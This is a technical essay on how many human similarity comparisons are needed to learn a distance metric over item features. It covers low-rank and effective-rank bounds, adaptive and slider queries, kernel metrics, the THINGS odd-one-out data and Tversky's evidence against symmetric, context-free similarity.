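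A tie narrows down the metric far more than an ordinary answer does. With the mugs A, B and C from the first section, the answer "B" allowed every matrix with 2c + 8b < 3a, whereas a tie would allow only those with 2c + 8b = 3a. Recovering a full-rank M up to scale takes p(p + 1)/2 − 1 ties, one fewer than the number of its independent entries.

For a low-rank M, a teacher can exploit the directions that don't affect the distance. For each of these p − r directions v, the teacher states that an item shifted along v is at distance zero from where it started. Because M is positive semidefinite, vᵀMv = 0 implies that Mv = 0, so one answer yields p equations at once. The r remaining directions require r(r + 1)/2 − 1 ties, and the total is

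r(r + 1)/2 + p − r − 1.

Kumar's summary table ends the formula with + 1, but the theorem and its proof end it with − 1. For p = 4,096 and r = 10, the formula with − 1 gives 4,140 answers, about a tenth of r times p.

The saving disappears when the agent must use randomly sampled items. A random direction almost never lies in the null space of M, so each tie yields only one equation and the agent needs p(p + 1)/2 − 1 ties, or about 8.4 million, whatever the rank. Kumar's learner makes no use of the rank. The counts for low-rank learning are smaller because a learner that searches only among rank-r matrices has far fewer unknowns.

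Kumar tested the theory on a rank-4 matrix with 10 features, taken from a model trained to predict a simple function of 10 variables. With 55 answers, most ways of choosing questions led to a matrix that predicted the function as well as the original did. The exception was a scheme that set on average 90% of each item's features to zero, which did poorly with the same number of answers. The number 55 is p(p + 1)/2, or one answer per distinct entry of the matrix, while the formula for an informed teacher would give only 15.

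A larger test used a matrix with 4,096 features and rank 512, derived from the internal activations of a language model trained on chess games. After an agent gave 134,912 answers using the eigenvectors of M, the entries of the learned matrix had a correlation of 0.94 with the true ones. With about 8.4 million answers built from pairs of features, the correlation was 0.98. With a million answers about randomly sampled sparse items, it was only 0.72.

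A computer, rather than a person, calculated all of these answers from the known matrix, without noise, and they rely on exact ties. As Kumar points out, ties have probability zero among sampled items, so the agent creates them by stretching one item's feature vector until the distances match. That requires knowing M and having items that can be stretched. There is generally no written answer whose feature vector is exactly 1.37 times another's. People also rarely report exact ties. A rater who has to choose between B and C cannot report one, and "about the same" covers a range of distances.

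### Questions that depend on earlier answers

A learner that doesn't know M can still approach a tie through a series of ordinary answers. Kumar and Dasgupta (2024), in *Learning Smooth Distance Functions via Queries*, do this by binary search. The learner first spends about p questions finding the single feature with the largest weight. It then takes another direction and asks whether a step in that direction is longer or shorter than a certain step along the reference feature. Depending on the answer, it adjusts the reference step and asks again, halving the range each time. After doing this for every feature and every pair of features, it solves the resulting linear equations. The total is at most

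(p(p + 1)/2) · log(2p²κ²/ε) + p

noiseless comparisons for an error of ε in M, scaled so that its largest diagonal entry is 1. Here κ is the ratio of M's largest eigenvalue to its smallest. For 10 features, κ = 10 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 980 comparisons with a base-2 logarithm, so each of the 55 ties costs about 18 ordinary answers.

Adaptive questions reduce the number of answers needed for high precision. Halving the error takes one more answer per direction, whereas the guarantee for random noisy questions required 16 times as many answers in total. However, the method doesn't benefit from low rank. The smallest eigenvalue of a low-rank M is zero, which makes κ infinite and the bound uninformative.

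Noise also removes much of the gain, since binary search converges on the questions people find hardest. Under the logistic link, a person facing a difference of g = 0.1 picks the nearer item only 52.5% of the time, and a learner needs about 1,600 answers to tell this from a coin flip with reasonable confidence. Results with less idealised methods are mixed. *Uncertainty Estimates for Ordinal Embeddings* (2019) reports that in many simulations none of the elaborate schemes for selecting triplets did significantly better than random choice. But *Active metric learning and classification using similarity queries* (2022) found that adding a few highly informative questions to a random batch can outperform methods designed to select whole batches.

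Choosing questions helps most when most random ones are uninformative. *Enriching ImageNet with Human Similarity Judgments and Psychological Embeddings* (2020) describes a collection of 50,000 photographs. A random question about them might be whether a fire engine is more like a banana, a squid or a tiara, which people answer more or less arbitrarily. The researchers instead fitted a model to the answers they had, used it to find questions with high expected information, collected answers to those and repeated the process.

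### Richer answers

The photograph study also got more information from each question. A participant saw one image with eight others, and picked and ranked the two most similar to it. The first choice is judged more similar than the other seven images, and the second more similar than the remaining six, so one response implies 13 triplet comparisons. These comparisons are not independent, because a moment of inattention can affect all of them. *Active Ordinal Querying for Tuplewise Similarity Learning* (2019) combines this kind of ranking with adaptive selection, using earlier answers to choose which group of items a person should rank next.

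A slider gives a number instead of an order. In the perceptual adjustment query of Xu, McRae and colleagues (2023), in *Perceptual adjustment queries and an inverted measurement paradigm for low-rank metric learning*, a person sees a reference item and a slider that gradually changes a second item, for example from an apple into a pear. The person stops where the two no longer seem similar. If the slider moves the item along a direction a and stops at position t, then

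t² · aᵀMa = y,

where y is the threshold between similar and different. This is one linear equation about M, as with Kumar's ties, but the person finds the point of equality and nobody needs to know M in advance.

Xu and colleagues compared the formats in a noiseless simulation with 50 features and rank 10. Reducing the error in M to 20% of M's size took about 600 answers with the slider and at least 1,000 with each of yes-or-no labels, triplets and rankings. The comparison doesn't account for time per answer, so the slider loses its advantage if each answer takes more than about 1.7 times as long as one in the best alternative format.

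With noisy answers, the stopping point enters the equation as a coefficient of M, so the noise biases the usual estimators, and collecting more answers does not remove the bias. The remedy is to ask about the same direction several times and average the responses. When noise is low, averaging is unnecessary, and on the order of rp answers are enough to begin recovering M. When noise is high, the number needed rises to r^1.5 · p. For p = 4,096 and r = 10, that is about 130,000 answers instead of 41,000, ignoring constants. The repeated answers can come from different people if they share one metric.

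A very low rank makes the slider less reliable, the opposite of its effect on triplets. Someone who judges mugs only by height would never stop a slider that only darkens the glaze. Random directions are seldom that extreme, but with few relevant directions aᵀMa is often close to zero, so t becomes huge. Xu and colleagues cut off the largest responses, but their theorem still requires a rank above 8. The slider also needs a realistic item at every point along its path. An image generator can produce such items, but there is no obvious way to slide continuously from one written answer to another.

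## What the bounds say when the metric is not low-rank

Premise 2, that only r directions in feature space affect a person's judgement, is probably false if taken literally. Someone who goes mainly by ten directions is likely to give a little weight to many others, and then every eigenvalue of M is positive and its rank is p. These small eigenvalues need not raise the number of comparisons needed from r times p to p², because the bound that Jain and colleagues proved depends on the sum of the eigenvalues, not on how many are nonzero.

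### Effective rank

The leading term of that bound is 4√(140 λ² s log p / m), where λ is the limit on the eigenvalue sum and s measures how strongly the items vary along their most variable direction. The rank r appears only because Jain and colleagues chose a matrix with r equal eigenvalues, which gives λ = p√r. The same theorem covers other metrics, each with its own λ.

To compare metrics fairly, we have to put them on the same scale. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues, sets a suitable one. Take Gaussian items with variance 1/p per feature, and consider one eigenvector of M with eigenvalue μ. If x, y and z now stand for the items' coordinates along that eigenvector, its contribution to the difference g is

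μ(z − y)(z + y − 2x).

The two brackets are independent, with variances 2/p and 6/p, so the contribution has variance 12μ²/p². Summing over all the eigenvectors gives g a variance of 12‖M‖²_F/p². In the isotropic corollary ‖M‖_F = p, so g has a standard deviation of √12, or about 3.5, however the eigenvalues are distributed. Metrics with the same Frobenius norm therefore produce answers that are about equally clear-cut.

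The effective rank of M is the squared sum of its eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares. Call it r_e. With ‖M‖_F = p, the definition gives λ² = r_e p², and isotropic features have s ≤ 5/p, so

λ²s ≤ r_e p² · 5/p = 5 r_e p.

The bound then requires on the order of r_e p/ε² comparisons, up to logarithmic factors, which is the earlier count with the effective rank r_e in place of the rank. The effective rank equals the rank when all the nonzero eigenvalues are equal and is smaller otherwise.

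The table applies this to four full-rank metrics with p = 4,096. Each metric's j-th largest eigenvalue is proportional to the expression in the first column. The count leaves out constants, logarithms and the desired accuracy.

| j-th eigenvalue | Effective rank | Effective rank × p | Share of g's variance from the top ten directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/j² | 2.5 | 10,000 | 99.97% |
| 1/j | 48 | 197,000 | 94% |
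| 1/√j | 1,800 | 7.4 million | 33% |
| constant | 4,096 | 16.8 million | 0.2% |

The first metric uses all 4,096 directions but needs only a quarter of the 41,000 comparisons needed for a rank-10 metric with equal eigenvalues. The second needs about five times as many as the rank-10 metric. The third still needs almost half as many as a metric with a flat spectrum, although its largest eigenvalue is 64 times its smallest.

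Suppose the eigenvalues fall like 1/jᵃ. If a is above 1, the effective rank approaches a constant as p grows, and the count is of order p. At a = 1, the count is of order p log² p. It grows like p to the power 3 − 2a when a is between 1/2 and 1, and like p² when a is below 1/2. With a = 3/4 and 4,096 features, the effective rank is about 316 and the count about 1.3 million. So the eigenvalues have to fall noticeably faster than 1/√j, but the metric doesn't have to be strictly low-rank. Whether the eigenvalues behind human judgements fall that fast is an empirical question.

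A flat metric can still take few comparisons to learn if the developer starts with a good guess. The ordinary straight-line distance has a flat spectrum, but a developer can write down its matrix, the identity, without collecting 16.8 million comparisons. Suppose the learner limits the nuclear norm of M − M₀, where M₀ is a reference metric chosen in advance. Because M₀ is fixed, coin flips match it only by luck, to a degree that doesn't grow with p. The proof therefore still holds with the eigenvalues of the correction M − M₀, taken in absolute value because some can be negative. Verma and Branson describe an algorithm, ITML, that keeps the learned metric close to a reference metric in a similar way.

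Research on one-bit compressed sensing uses a related definition. The problem there is to recover an unknown signal from the signs of measurements, much as a noiseless triplet answer gives only the sign of g. *Near-Optimal Lower Bounds on One-Bit Compressed Sensing of Approximately Sparse Signals* (2026) calls a matrix approximately low-rank if it lies within a Frobenius ball and has a small nuclear norm. For matrices on the surface of the ball, this caps the effective rank.

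### Uneven features and other scales

Features in a real system rarely vary equally in every direction. For Gaussian items with covariance matrix Σ, the variance of g is 12 times the squared Frobenius norm of Σ^½MΣ^½. If M and Σ share eigenvectors, each eigenvalue of this product is a weight in M times the variance of the items in that direction, so a direction contributes to the variance of g only if the person cares about it and the items differ in it.

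If a person's metric is flat and the feature variances fall like 1/j, the products also fall like 1/j, so their effective rank is 48 rather than 4,096. But applying the theorem directly gives a higher count than before, because the largest variance s rises from 1/4,096 to about 0.11. With g kept at its usual scale, λ²s comes to about 91 million. If the developer first rescales the features so that they vary equally in every direction, the count falls to 197,000. Rescaling leaves the set of possible metrics unchanged but changes which of them have a small nuclear norm. It requires enough items to estimate the variances, but no human answers.

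Uneven variance can also increase the number of comparisons the learner needs. If a person's weight on direction j is proportional to 1/j and the variance along that direction is proportional to j, the products of weight and variance are all equal, and the learner again needs on the order of p² comparisons.

The convention for the scale of M can make a metric that needs many comparisons appear to need few. If the largest eigenvalue is fixed at 1, as Verma and Branson do, the squared Frobenius norm that determines their count for same/different labels is 1.1, 1.6, 8.9 and 4,096 for the four spectra in the table. By that measure, the 1/√j metric is almost as easy to learn as the first two, again because its distances are tiny. With isotropic features of length about 1, the average squared distance between two items is about 0.06 under this metric, compared with 2 under the flat metric.

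### The price of near-low rank

The error also falls faster as answers accumulate when the metric is exactly low-rank. Statisticians describe intermediate cases by raising each singular value to a power q between 0 and 1 and limiting the sum. At q = 0 the sum counts the nonzero singular values, which gives the rank, and at q = 1 it is the nuclear norm. *Fast global convergence of gradient methods for high-dimensional statistical recovery* (2011) notes that for q above 0, this limit allows matrices of every rank but forces their singular values to decay.

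For these classes, *Learning from Comparisons and Choices* (2017) gives a rate at which the typical error in a matrix learned from comparisons falls: m to the power −(2 − q)/4, up to logarithms. Halving the error therefore takes 4 times as many comparisons when the matrix has exactly low rank, about 6.3 times as many at q = 1/2, and 16 times as many at q = 1. The rate at q = 1 matches the fourth-root rate in the recovery guarantee for M, which also assumes a nuclear-norm limit. Assuming only a small eigenvalue sum gives a guarantee that covers a much larger class of metrics, but the guaranteed error falls more slowly.

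Nuclear-norm estimation can be used whether the matrix is exactly or only approximately low-rank. *Estimation of (near) low-rank matrices with noise and high-dimensional scaling* (2009) proves error bounds for both cases, and *Tight oracle bounds for low-rank matrix recovery* (2010) has a bound that extends to full-rank matrices with a good low-rank approximation. Each measurement in the 2010 paper is a weighted sum of the matrix's entries, which carries more information than a choice between two items. Any method needs at least (2p − r)r such measurements to recover every p by p matrix of rank r, which is 81,820 for p = 4,096 and r = 10. (A symmetric matrix has about half as many free parameters.) Nuclear-norm minimisation needs only a constant multiple of this minimum, with no logarithmic factor.

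### When the learner imposes too low a rank

Many practical systems fix the number of rows of L, say at ten, instead of limiting a norm, and then search for the best L of that shape. If M has more than ten relevant directions, some error remains no matter how many answers the system collects.

Excess risk compares the learned matrix with the best one in the allowed class, so it does not include the error caused by restricting the rank. With enough data, a rank-10 learner gets close to the best rank-10 matrix and its excess risk approaches zero, but more data does not shrink the gap between that matrix and the person's true metric. A bound can therefore guarantee small excess risk even when the learner predicts poorly.

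The four spectra show how large the gap can be. For isotropic Gaussian features, keeping the ten largest eigenvalues of M and setting the rest to zero gives the rank-10 matrix with the smallest average squared error in g. A learner that found exactly this matrix would disagree with the true metric on about 1% of random triplets when the eigenvalues fall like 1/j², 10% when they fall like 1/j, 32% when they fall like 1/√j, and 48% when they are constant, compared with 50% for guessing.

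In the 1/j case, a developer might accept the loss from learning only ten directions. This takes on the order of 41,000 comparisons, instead of 197,000 for the whole metric, and the additional mistakes fall mostly on questions that are nearly tied. In the 1/√j case, ten directions are not enough, and the developer may have trouble finding this out.

The missing directions can be hard to detect from comparisons. With Gaussian features, their contribution to g is statistically independent of the part the learner models and is positive as often as negative, so it behaves like noise. A careful person who uses 4,096 directions therefore produces much the same data as a careless person who uses ten, and the learner models the unexplained answers as human inconsistency.

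Raising the rank and testing the predictions on new questions helps only if there are enough answers. Each additional direction adds about p parameters to estimate. In the 1/√j case, the eleventh direction accounts for 1% of g's variance, so with 41,000 comparisons the errors in estimating it can easily outweigh what it contributes. If accuracy stops improving at rank 10, either the person uses few directions or the developer has too few answers to learn more of them.

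Repeating questions is more informative. When the same person answers the same triplet again, the noise varies but the contribution of the missing directions stays the same. If people repeat their own answers 95% of the time and a model trained on plenty of data predicts only 70% of answers correctly, the model is missing something that affects those answers. Random sampling rarely allows this check, because even 200 items give almost four million triplets, and few come up twice.

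Leaving out some directions barely changes the answers. If a metric has ten eigenvalues of 1,295 and the rest are zero, its Frobenius norm is 4,096. Adding 10 to every eigenvalue raises the average squared distance between two items from 6.3 to 26.3, so more than three quarters of it now comes from the addition. But in so many dimensions, random items are almost equally far apart in ordinary distance, so the addition raises all squared distances by nearly the same amount. It contributes only about 0.5 to the typical size of g, compared with 3.5 from the original ten directions. This is an approximate version of the ambiguity with the three equidistant mugs. A rank-10 learner would predict triplets well but get most of the distance wrong. The error would show up once someone compared the learned distance with a threshold, as same/different labels require.

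### Metrics that are not linear in the features

The rank of a metric depends on the features as well as on the person. In one simulation by Tatli and colleagues, items lie on a spiral in the plane, and the true distance between two items is the length of the curve between them. An item's position along the curve is a single number, so with that number as a feature the metric would have rank 1. But the system only has the two coordinates in the plane, and no Mahalanobis distance over them can match distances along the curve, because points on neighbouring turns are close in the plane and far apart along the spiral.

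The remedy is to expand the features before learning a metric. With a quadratic expansion, a mug described by height and glaze gains the features height², height × glaze and glaze². For 4,096 features, this gives about 8.4 million products. A kernel is a function that computes the inner product of two expanded vectors directly from the original ones, so the system never has to compute the expanded vectors themselves. Some kernels, including the widely used Gaussian kernel, correspond to infinitely many features.

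Tatli and colleagues reduce the resulting problem to a finite one. The m training questions involve at most 3m items, and only the part of the metric that acts on the span of those items can affect the fit. The algorithm computes the kernel between every pair of items, centres this table and uses its eigenvectors to give each item at most 3m coordinates. It then learns an ordinary metric matrix over these coordinates by convex optimisation. For a new item, it computes the kernel between that item and each training item, then projects the result onto the same coordinates.

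Their two theorems differ in the norm that they limit. Suppose that expanded feature vectors have length at most 1 and the loss has a slope of at most 1. If the Frobenius norm of the metric is at most λ_F, then with probability at least 1 − δ

excess risk ≤ 4λ_F √(6/m) + 12λ_F √(2 log(2/δ)/m).

If instead the nuclear norm is at most λ, then

excess risk ≤ 4λ (√(12 log(3m)/m) + 2 log(3m)/m) + 12λ √(2 log(2/δ)/m).

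The constants 6 and 12 are slightly too small, because the proof bounds the squared Frobenius norm of a question's matrix by 6 when it can reach 16. This does not change the scaling. The proofs work the same way as the one for linear metrics. Neither formula includes the number of features, since m questions involve at most 3m directions.

With infinitely many features, these norms are finite only if the eigenvalues decay fast enough. If the jth eigenvalue decays like 1/j², both theorems apply. If it decays like 1/j, only the Frobenius version applies, because the squares of the eigenvalues have a finite sum but the eigenvalues themselves do not. If it decays like 1/√j, neither theorem applies.

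Tatli and colleagues scale the metric differently in their two examples. For a linear metric with p features, they take the Frobenius norm to be of order p, so the first theorem gives the p² count already mentioned. In their quadratic example, they set the nonzero eigenvalues to 1. A metric that uses only k of the products then has nuclear norm k, and the second theorem gives a count of k² log k. If the metric uses all the products, its nuclear norm is of order p² and the count is p⁴ log p. Ignoring the logarithmic factors, these counts are 100 and 2.8 × 10¹⁴ for k = 10 and p = 4,096.

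Much of this contrast comes from the choice of scale and theorem. At unit eigenvalues, the metric with more directions also produces larger distances. At equal Frobenius norms, λ² is proportional to the effective rank, and the second theorem's counts differ by a factor of about 840,000 rather than roughly the square of that. The first theorem gives much smaller counts for the same two metrics, of order k and p²/2, or 10 and 8.4 million. Since a matrix's Frobenius norm never exceeds its nuclear norm, the first bound is better for every metric, so the second bound alone is not a reason for a learner to favour low rank.

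The simulation with the Gaussian kernel gives better evidence that effective rank matters. Tatli and colleagues drew r random reference points and let the true distance depend only on an item's kernel values with those points. They scaled the metric to keep the Frobenius norm of its coefficients fixed as r changed. The first theorem would predict roughly the same number of triplets at every rank, while the second would predict growth in proportion to r. Both predictions are approximate because the reference points' expanded features overlap. The count rose from about 1,000 triplets at rank 2 to about 5,000 at rank 10, which matches the second prediction. In another test, accuracy fell as the rank rose from 2 to 10, both with 5,000 noiseless triplets and with 10,000 triplets, about 5% of which had wrong answers.

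### Food-100

Tatli and colleagues also tested kernels on human answers, using Food-100, a collection of 100 food photographs with 190,376 triplet comparisons from Amazon Mechanical Turk workers. They took features from a late layer of AlexNet, an image-recognition network, and compressed them to two numbers per photograph with PaCMAP, a nonlinear method. In each round they kept 20 photographs out of training but drew the test questions from the full set, so if photographs appear about equally often, roughly half of the test questions involved at least one unseen photograph.

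The Gaussian kernel performed best of the five kernels, ahead of the linear one. Each kernel was about as accurate on the test questions as on the training questions, so the metrics generalised well. The ranking shows that a nonlinear metric on these two numbers captures something that a linear one misses. People's judgements could still be linear in AlexNet's own features, because PaCMAP may have distorted a simple structure that the kernel then recovered. The experiment also cannot test for low rank in the original features, since a linear metric on two numbers has rank at most 2.

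### No features at all

In the most general case the system knows nothing about the items except their names, and the distance between any two of them can be any number. Alon and colleagues require only that the distance from A to B equals the distance from B to A and that there are no ties. They prove that, for n items and a failure probability of δ, the sample complexity is

Θ((n²/ε) · polylog(1/ε, 1/δ))

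if some distance function explains every answer, and

Θ((n²/ε²) · polylog(1/ε, 1/δ))

if none does, as with noisy human answers. Θ means that the upper and lower bounds agree up to a constant, and polylog stands for powers of logarithms.

The upper bound holds because the class cannot fit every possible set of answers to n² different triplet questions. Any n² different triplets must include at least n with the same head item x. If we draw a line between the two items that each of these n questions compares, there are at least as many lines as items, so some of the lines form a loop. The answers around the loop can then put each item closer to x than the next, which would make the first item closer to x than itself, and no distance function allows that.

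The lower bound comes from putting the items in a fixed order and, for each head item, asking only about neighbouring pairs among the items after it. These (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 questions form a chain with no loop, so any pattern of answers is consistent. Alon and colleagues choose all the distances between n and 2n, so no detour through a third item is shorter than the direct route. Requiring the distance to obey this triangle inequality therefore doesn't reduce the order of the lower bound.

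With 4,096 items and ε = 0.1, the formulas give about 168 million comparisons in the first case and 1.7 billion in the second, noisy case, before constants and logarithms. Both are well below the 34 billion possible triplets. With 200 items, the noisy count is 4 million, slightly more than the 3.9 million possible triplets, so the guarantee saves nothing over asking about every triplet once. Alon and colleagues suggest sorting the items into groups first and learning distances between groups. With 50 groups, n² drops from 16.8 million to 2,500, but the system then treats all the items in a group as interchangeable.

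The n² for arbitrary distances matches the p² for a flat metric matrix, since n items have n(n − 1)/2 distances and a symmetric p × p matrix has p(p + 1)/2 distinct entries. But a metric over features, unlike a table of arbitrary distances, also covers new items. Once a shop has learned M, it can compute the distance from a new product to all the others without asking anyone.

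## Whether human similarity judgements come from a low-dimensional metric

Only data on people can show how fast the eigenvalues fall, and whether one fixed metric lies behind people's answers at all. The largest collection of such data uses THINGS, a database of photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. Zheng, Baker and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior*, showed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk three unlabelled photographs at a time and asked for the odd one out. Someone who picks the car from a suit, a flamingo and a car has in effect answered two triplet comparisons, judging that the suit is more like the flamingo than the car and that the flamingo is more like the suit than the car.

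Their method, sparse positive similarity embedding (SPoSE), gives each object i a list uᵢ of non-negative numbers, one per dimension. The similarity of two objects is sᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀuⱼ, and the probability that a person pairs i with j when k is the third object is

exp(sᵢⱼ) / (exp(sᵢⱼ) + exp(sᵢₖ) + exp(sⱼₖ)).

The objects have no feature vectors here, so the algorithm learns r coordinates for each, as in the problem that Alon and colleagues analysed. It searches for coordinates that make the observed answers likely, with a penalty proportional to the sum of all the coordinates. Zheng and colleagues started with 90 dimensions and discarded the many that the penalty shrank almost to zero, which left 49. Many of the 49 are easy to name, such as "animal", "made of metal" and "red".

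Hebart, Zheng and two co-authors published a fuller analysis in 2020. In a commentary on it, *How the mind sees the world*, Riesenhuber (2020) reports that around 5,000 people took part and that 6 to 11 dimensions per object were enough to achieve 95–99% of the model's performance, though the dimensions differed between objects. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023) expanded the collection to 4.70 million judgements from 12,340 people, and the same method then yielded 66 dimensions.

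| | First release | Full release |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements | 1.45 million | 4.70 million |
| Share of the 1.06 billion possible triplets | 0.14% | 0.44% |
| Dimensions found | 49 | 66 |
| Dimensions × objects | 90,846 | 122,364 |
| Judgements per coordinate | 16 | 38 |
| Correct predictions on new triplets | 64.6% | 64.1% |
| Noise ceiling | 68.9% | 67.7–68.7% |

The noise ceiling is the accuracy of a predictor that always names the most popular answer. People disagree about many triplets, so no model that ignores who is answering can do better. Guessing is right 33.3% of the time, and the 66 dimensions achieve nearly 90% of the possible improvement over that.

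People agree with their own earlier judgements much more often than they agree with each other. Hebart and colleagues showed some triplets to the same person twice and estimated a ceiling of 86% for predictions tailored to that person, though memory may have raised this figure because the repeat came only 16 to 20 triplets later. The model scores 22 points below this ceiling. About 18 of those points lie above the crowd's ceiling and reflect differences between people or the effect of memory, so errors in the model of the average person account for at most about four points.

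### How many judgements it took

If the similarities among 1,854 objects were arbitrary, a model would need a separate value for each of the 1.72 million pairs. In the first release, each pair appeared together only about 2.5 times, far too seldom to estimate its similarity separately, so the near-ceiling accuracy depends on structure that the objects share. Zheng and colleagues also tested this directly by removing every triplet that contained two or more of 48 chosen objects, refitting the model, and collecting 43,200 new judgements that covered every triplet of the 48. The predicted and observed similarities correlated at 0.90, although the training data contained none of these pairs.

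Muttenthaler, McClure and colleagues (2022), in *VICE*, prove a sample size for embeddings of this kind. Suppose we round every coordinate to one of five values. There are then 5ⁿʳ possible embeddings of n objects in r dimensions, and a standard inequality, applied to each of them, keeps the true error within ε of the training error for all of them at once, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

m ≥ (nr log 5 + log(1/δ)) / (2ε²).

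For 1,854 objects, 66 dimensions, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, this comes to 9.8 million judgements. This count has the same nr/ε² form as the one by Alon and colleagues. A research team could collect that many judgements, but not the 400 billion from the theorem for isotropic features.

In practice, far fewer judgements were enough. Accuracy had already levelled off with the first release. Muttenthaler and colleagues also trained on 5% of that release, roughly 70,000 judgements, which is fewer than the number of coordinates. SPoSE did only slightly better than guessing, but their own method, VICE, did much better. VICE builds in the assumption that most coordinates are near zero and a few are large, which makes up for some of the missing data.

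The share of triplets sampled is less informative than the number of judgements per coordinate, because the number of triplets grows as n³ and the number of coordinates grows as nr. *Revealing Key Dimensions Underlying the Recognition of Dynamic Human Actions* used 1.25 million judgements of 768 short videos. That is about a quarter as many judgements as in the full THINGS release, but they cover 1.6% of the possible triplets, nearly four times the share covered in THINGS.

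### Why 66 is not the true rank

The penalty in SPoSE affects how many dimensions the algorithm finds. Let v₁ and v₂ be two dimensions, each a column with one number per object, that differ only by a small column Δ. If the algorithm replaces both with the single column (v₁ + v₂)/√2, the table of similarities changes by only ½ΔΔᵀ, while the penalty on these coordinates falls by 29%. The algorithm therefore merges the two unless the answers are strong enough evidence that they differ. Zheng and colleagues note that a penalty on the squares of the coordinates would not encourage this merging.

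VICE uses a different penalty and keeps a dimension only if more than five objects have coordinates on it that are above zero with high confidence. On the same THINGS data, VICE found 44 dimensions on average and predicted 63.8% of the answers correctly, while SPoSE found 52 and predicted 63.7%. On judgements of 36 foods, VICE found 5 dimensions and SPoSE found 16, with almost the same accuracy. We therefore can't determine from these data whether people compare the foods along 5 dimensions or 16.

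More data also produces more dimensions. With the full THINGS release, some of the original 49 dimensions split, for instance into "plant-related" and "green". Overall accuracy did not improve, but predictions of similarity within a category, such as animals or vehicles, improved on seven of eight separate datasets. Hebart and colleagues had extrapolated from the first release that the number of dimensions would level off at around 67.5. That limit applies to SPoSE on random triplets of these 1,854 objects, which seldom contain three animals and so provide little evidence about finer distinctions between animals.

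The number of dimensions also depends on the range of objects. *Core dimensions of human material perception* reports 36 dimensions for 600 images of materials. Other researchers have applied further stopping rules to the THINGS data. *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data* (2026) chooses the rank that best predicts held-out judgements, and *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) keeps just enough directions of the released embedding to explain 95% of its variance.

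The way variance is spread across the embedding's dimensions is more useful than the number of dimensions. Gauthaman and Bonner (2025), in *Shared high-dimensional latent structure in the neural and mental representations of objects*, used 720 of the objects to compute the variance of the 66-dimensional embedding along each of its principal directions. The variances follow a power law across all 66 directions, with no sudden drop. Gauthaman and Bonner expect this pattern to continue well beyond 66 directions once the method no longer forces coordinates to be sparse and positive.

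These variances determine the effective rank that matters for the sample size. If the j-th variance is proportional to 1/j, 66 directions have an effective rank of 14, and the first 52 account for 95% of the variance. If the same law continued through all 1,854 possible directions, the effective rank would rise to about 40. If the variances were proportional to 1/√j instead, extending the law from 66 to 1,854 directions would raise the effective rank from 46 to nearly 900, and with 1/j² it would stay at 2.5. So premise 2 is false as a statement about exact rank, and how close it is to true depends on the exponent and on how far the law extends.

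### From network features to human answers

The THINGS embeddings have coordinates only for objects in the dataset. Premise 1 is about features the system already has, which for photographs are usually a neural network's activations. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) multiplies a network's p features by a learned p by p matrix of unrestricted rank, computes the similarities among three images, and converts them into odd-one-out probabilities. The paper warns in its subtitle that the best-fitting model isn't the right one.

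With 4,096 features and 1,854 photographs, the photographs' feature vectors will normally be linearly independent. An unrestricted linear map can then reproduce any embedding of these photographs, however poor the features are. A good fit on new triplets of the same photographs therefore does not show that human similarity is linear in the features. Evidence for that has to come from photographs of objects that were not in the training data.

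A stricter test is to regress the 49 SPoSE dimensions on a network's features, which gives a linear map of rank at most 49. For good networks, the map's predictions stay accurate on new images and new kinds of object when the collection is broad, but they are poor within a single category, such as furniture or fruit. A linear low-rank map is therefore enough to distinguish very different objects roughly as people do, but the maps fitted so far miss much of what people notice when all the items are alike.

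### Symmetry and the triangle inequality

A metric can predict similarity judgements well on average even if those judgements systematically violate the assumptions behind every metric. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, tested these assumptions one by one, starting with symmetry. A Mahalanobis distance from A to B always equals the distance from B to A. Tversky had two groups of 77 Israeli students rate the similarity of 21 pairs of countries. One group rated how similar the first country was to the second, and the other rated the reverse. On average, students gave higher ratings when the less prominent country came first. For example, they rated North Korea as more similar to China than China to North Korea.

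The effect also appears in tasks without a rating question. In an experiment Tversky ran with Yoav Cohen, 32 people saw two block letters flash up one after the other and pressed a key to say whether they were the same. They knew one of the letters, the standard, in advance. They wrongly answered "same" 17.1% of the time when the standard contained the other letter, as E contains F, and 12.4% of the time when the other letter contained the standard. In older data on Morse code, the order of a short and a long signal made an average difference of 3.3 percentage points. These asymmetries are reliable but modest, and Tversky accepts that symmetry is a useful approximation in many settings.

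Tversky offers an example against the triangle inequality, based on William James, but no experiment. Jamaica is similar to Cuba because it is nearby, and Cuba was similar to Russia because of its politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar. The distance from Jamaica to Russia thus seems greater than the distance from Jamaica to Cuba plus the distance from Cuba to Russia. As Tversky says, judgements of order can't easily refute the inequality, because adding a large enough constant to every distance makes any set of distances satisfy it without changing their order.

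The learning theory also requires less than the example suggests, because its answers depend on squared distances, which need not obey the triangle inequality. Three points in a row, one unit apart, have squared distances of 1, 1 and 4, and 4 is more than 1 + 1. The more serious difficulty is that the metric's weights may change from one pair to the next, since people compare Jamaica with Cuba by geography and Cuba with Russia by politics.

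### Effects of context

Tversky showed such changes with drawings of faces. One group of 50 people saw a neutral face and chose the most similar of three others: one frowning and two smiling. For a second group, another frowning face replaced one of the smiling ones. Of the two faces that both groups could choose, the frowning one got 44% of the choices in the first group and 12% in the second, and the smiling one got 42% and 80%.

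The result was similar for countries. When the students were asked whether Sweden, Poland or Hungary was most similar to Austria, 49% chose Sweden and 36% chose Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, 14% chose Sweden and 60% chose Hungary. Across 20 such pairs of sets, replacing one option shifted the choices for the other two by an average of 9 percentage points in the predicted direction. Tversky's explanation is that people group the items and give more weight to the features that separate the groups. Poland and Hungary make communism stand out, so Austria is grouped with Sweden, while Sweden and Norway make Scandinavia stand out, so Austria is grouped with Hungary.

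Could Norway simply have taken votes from Sweden, which it resembles? That would require no change in anyone's metric. But if similarities were fixed, with or without random noise, an additional option could only reduce the share of those already there. The frowning face would then have got at least 44% against the smiling face alone, and the smiling face at least 80% against the frowning one. These add up to 124%, and with 50 people in each group, chance is an unlikely explanation. No fixed metric can produce these choices, even if every person has a different one. (For Sweden and Hungary the sum is 109%, which is within sampling error.)

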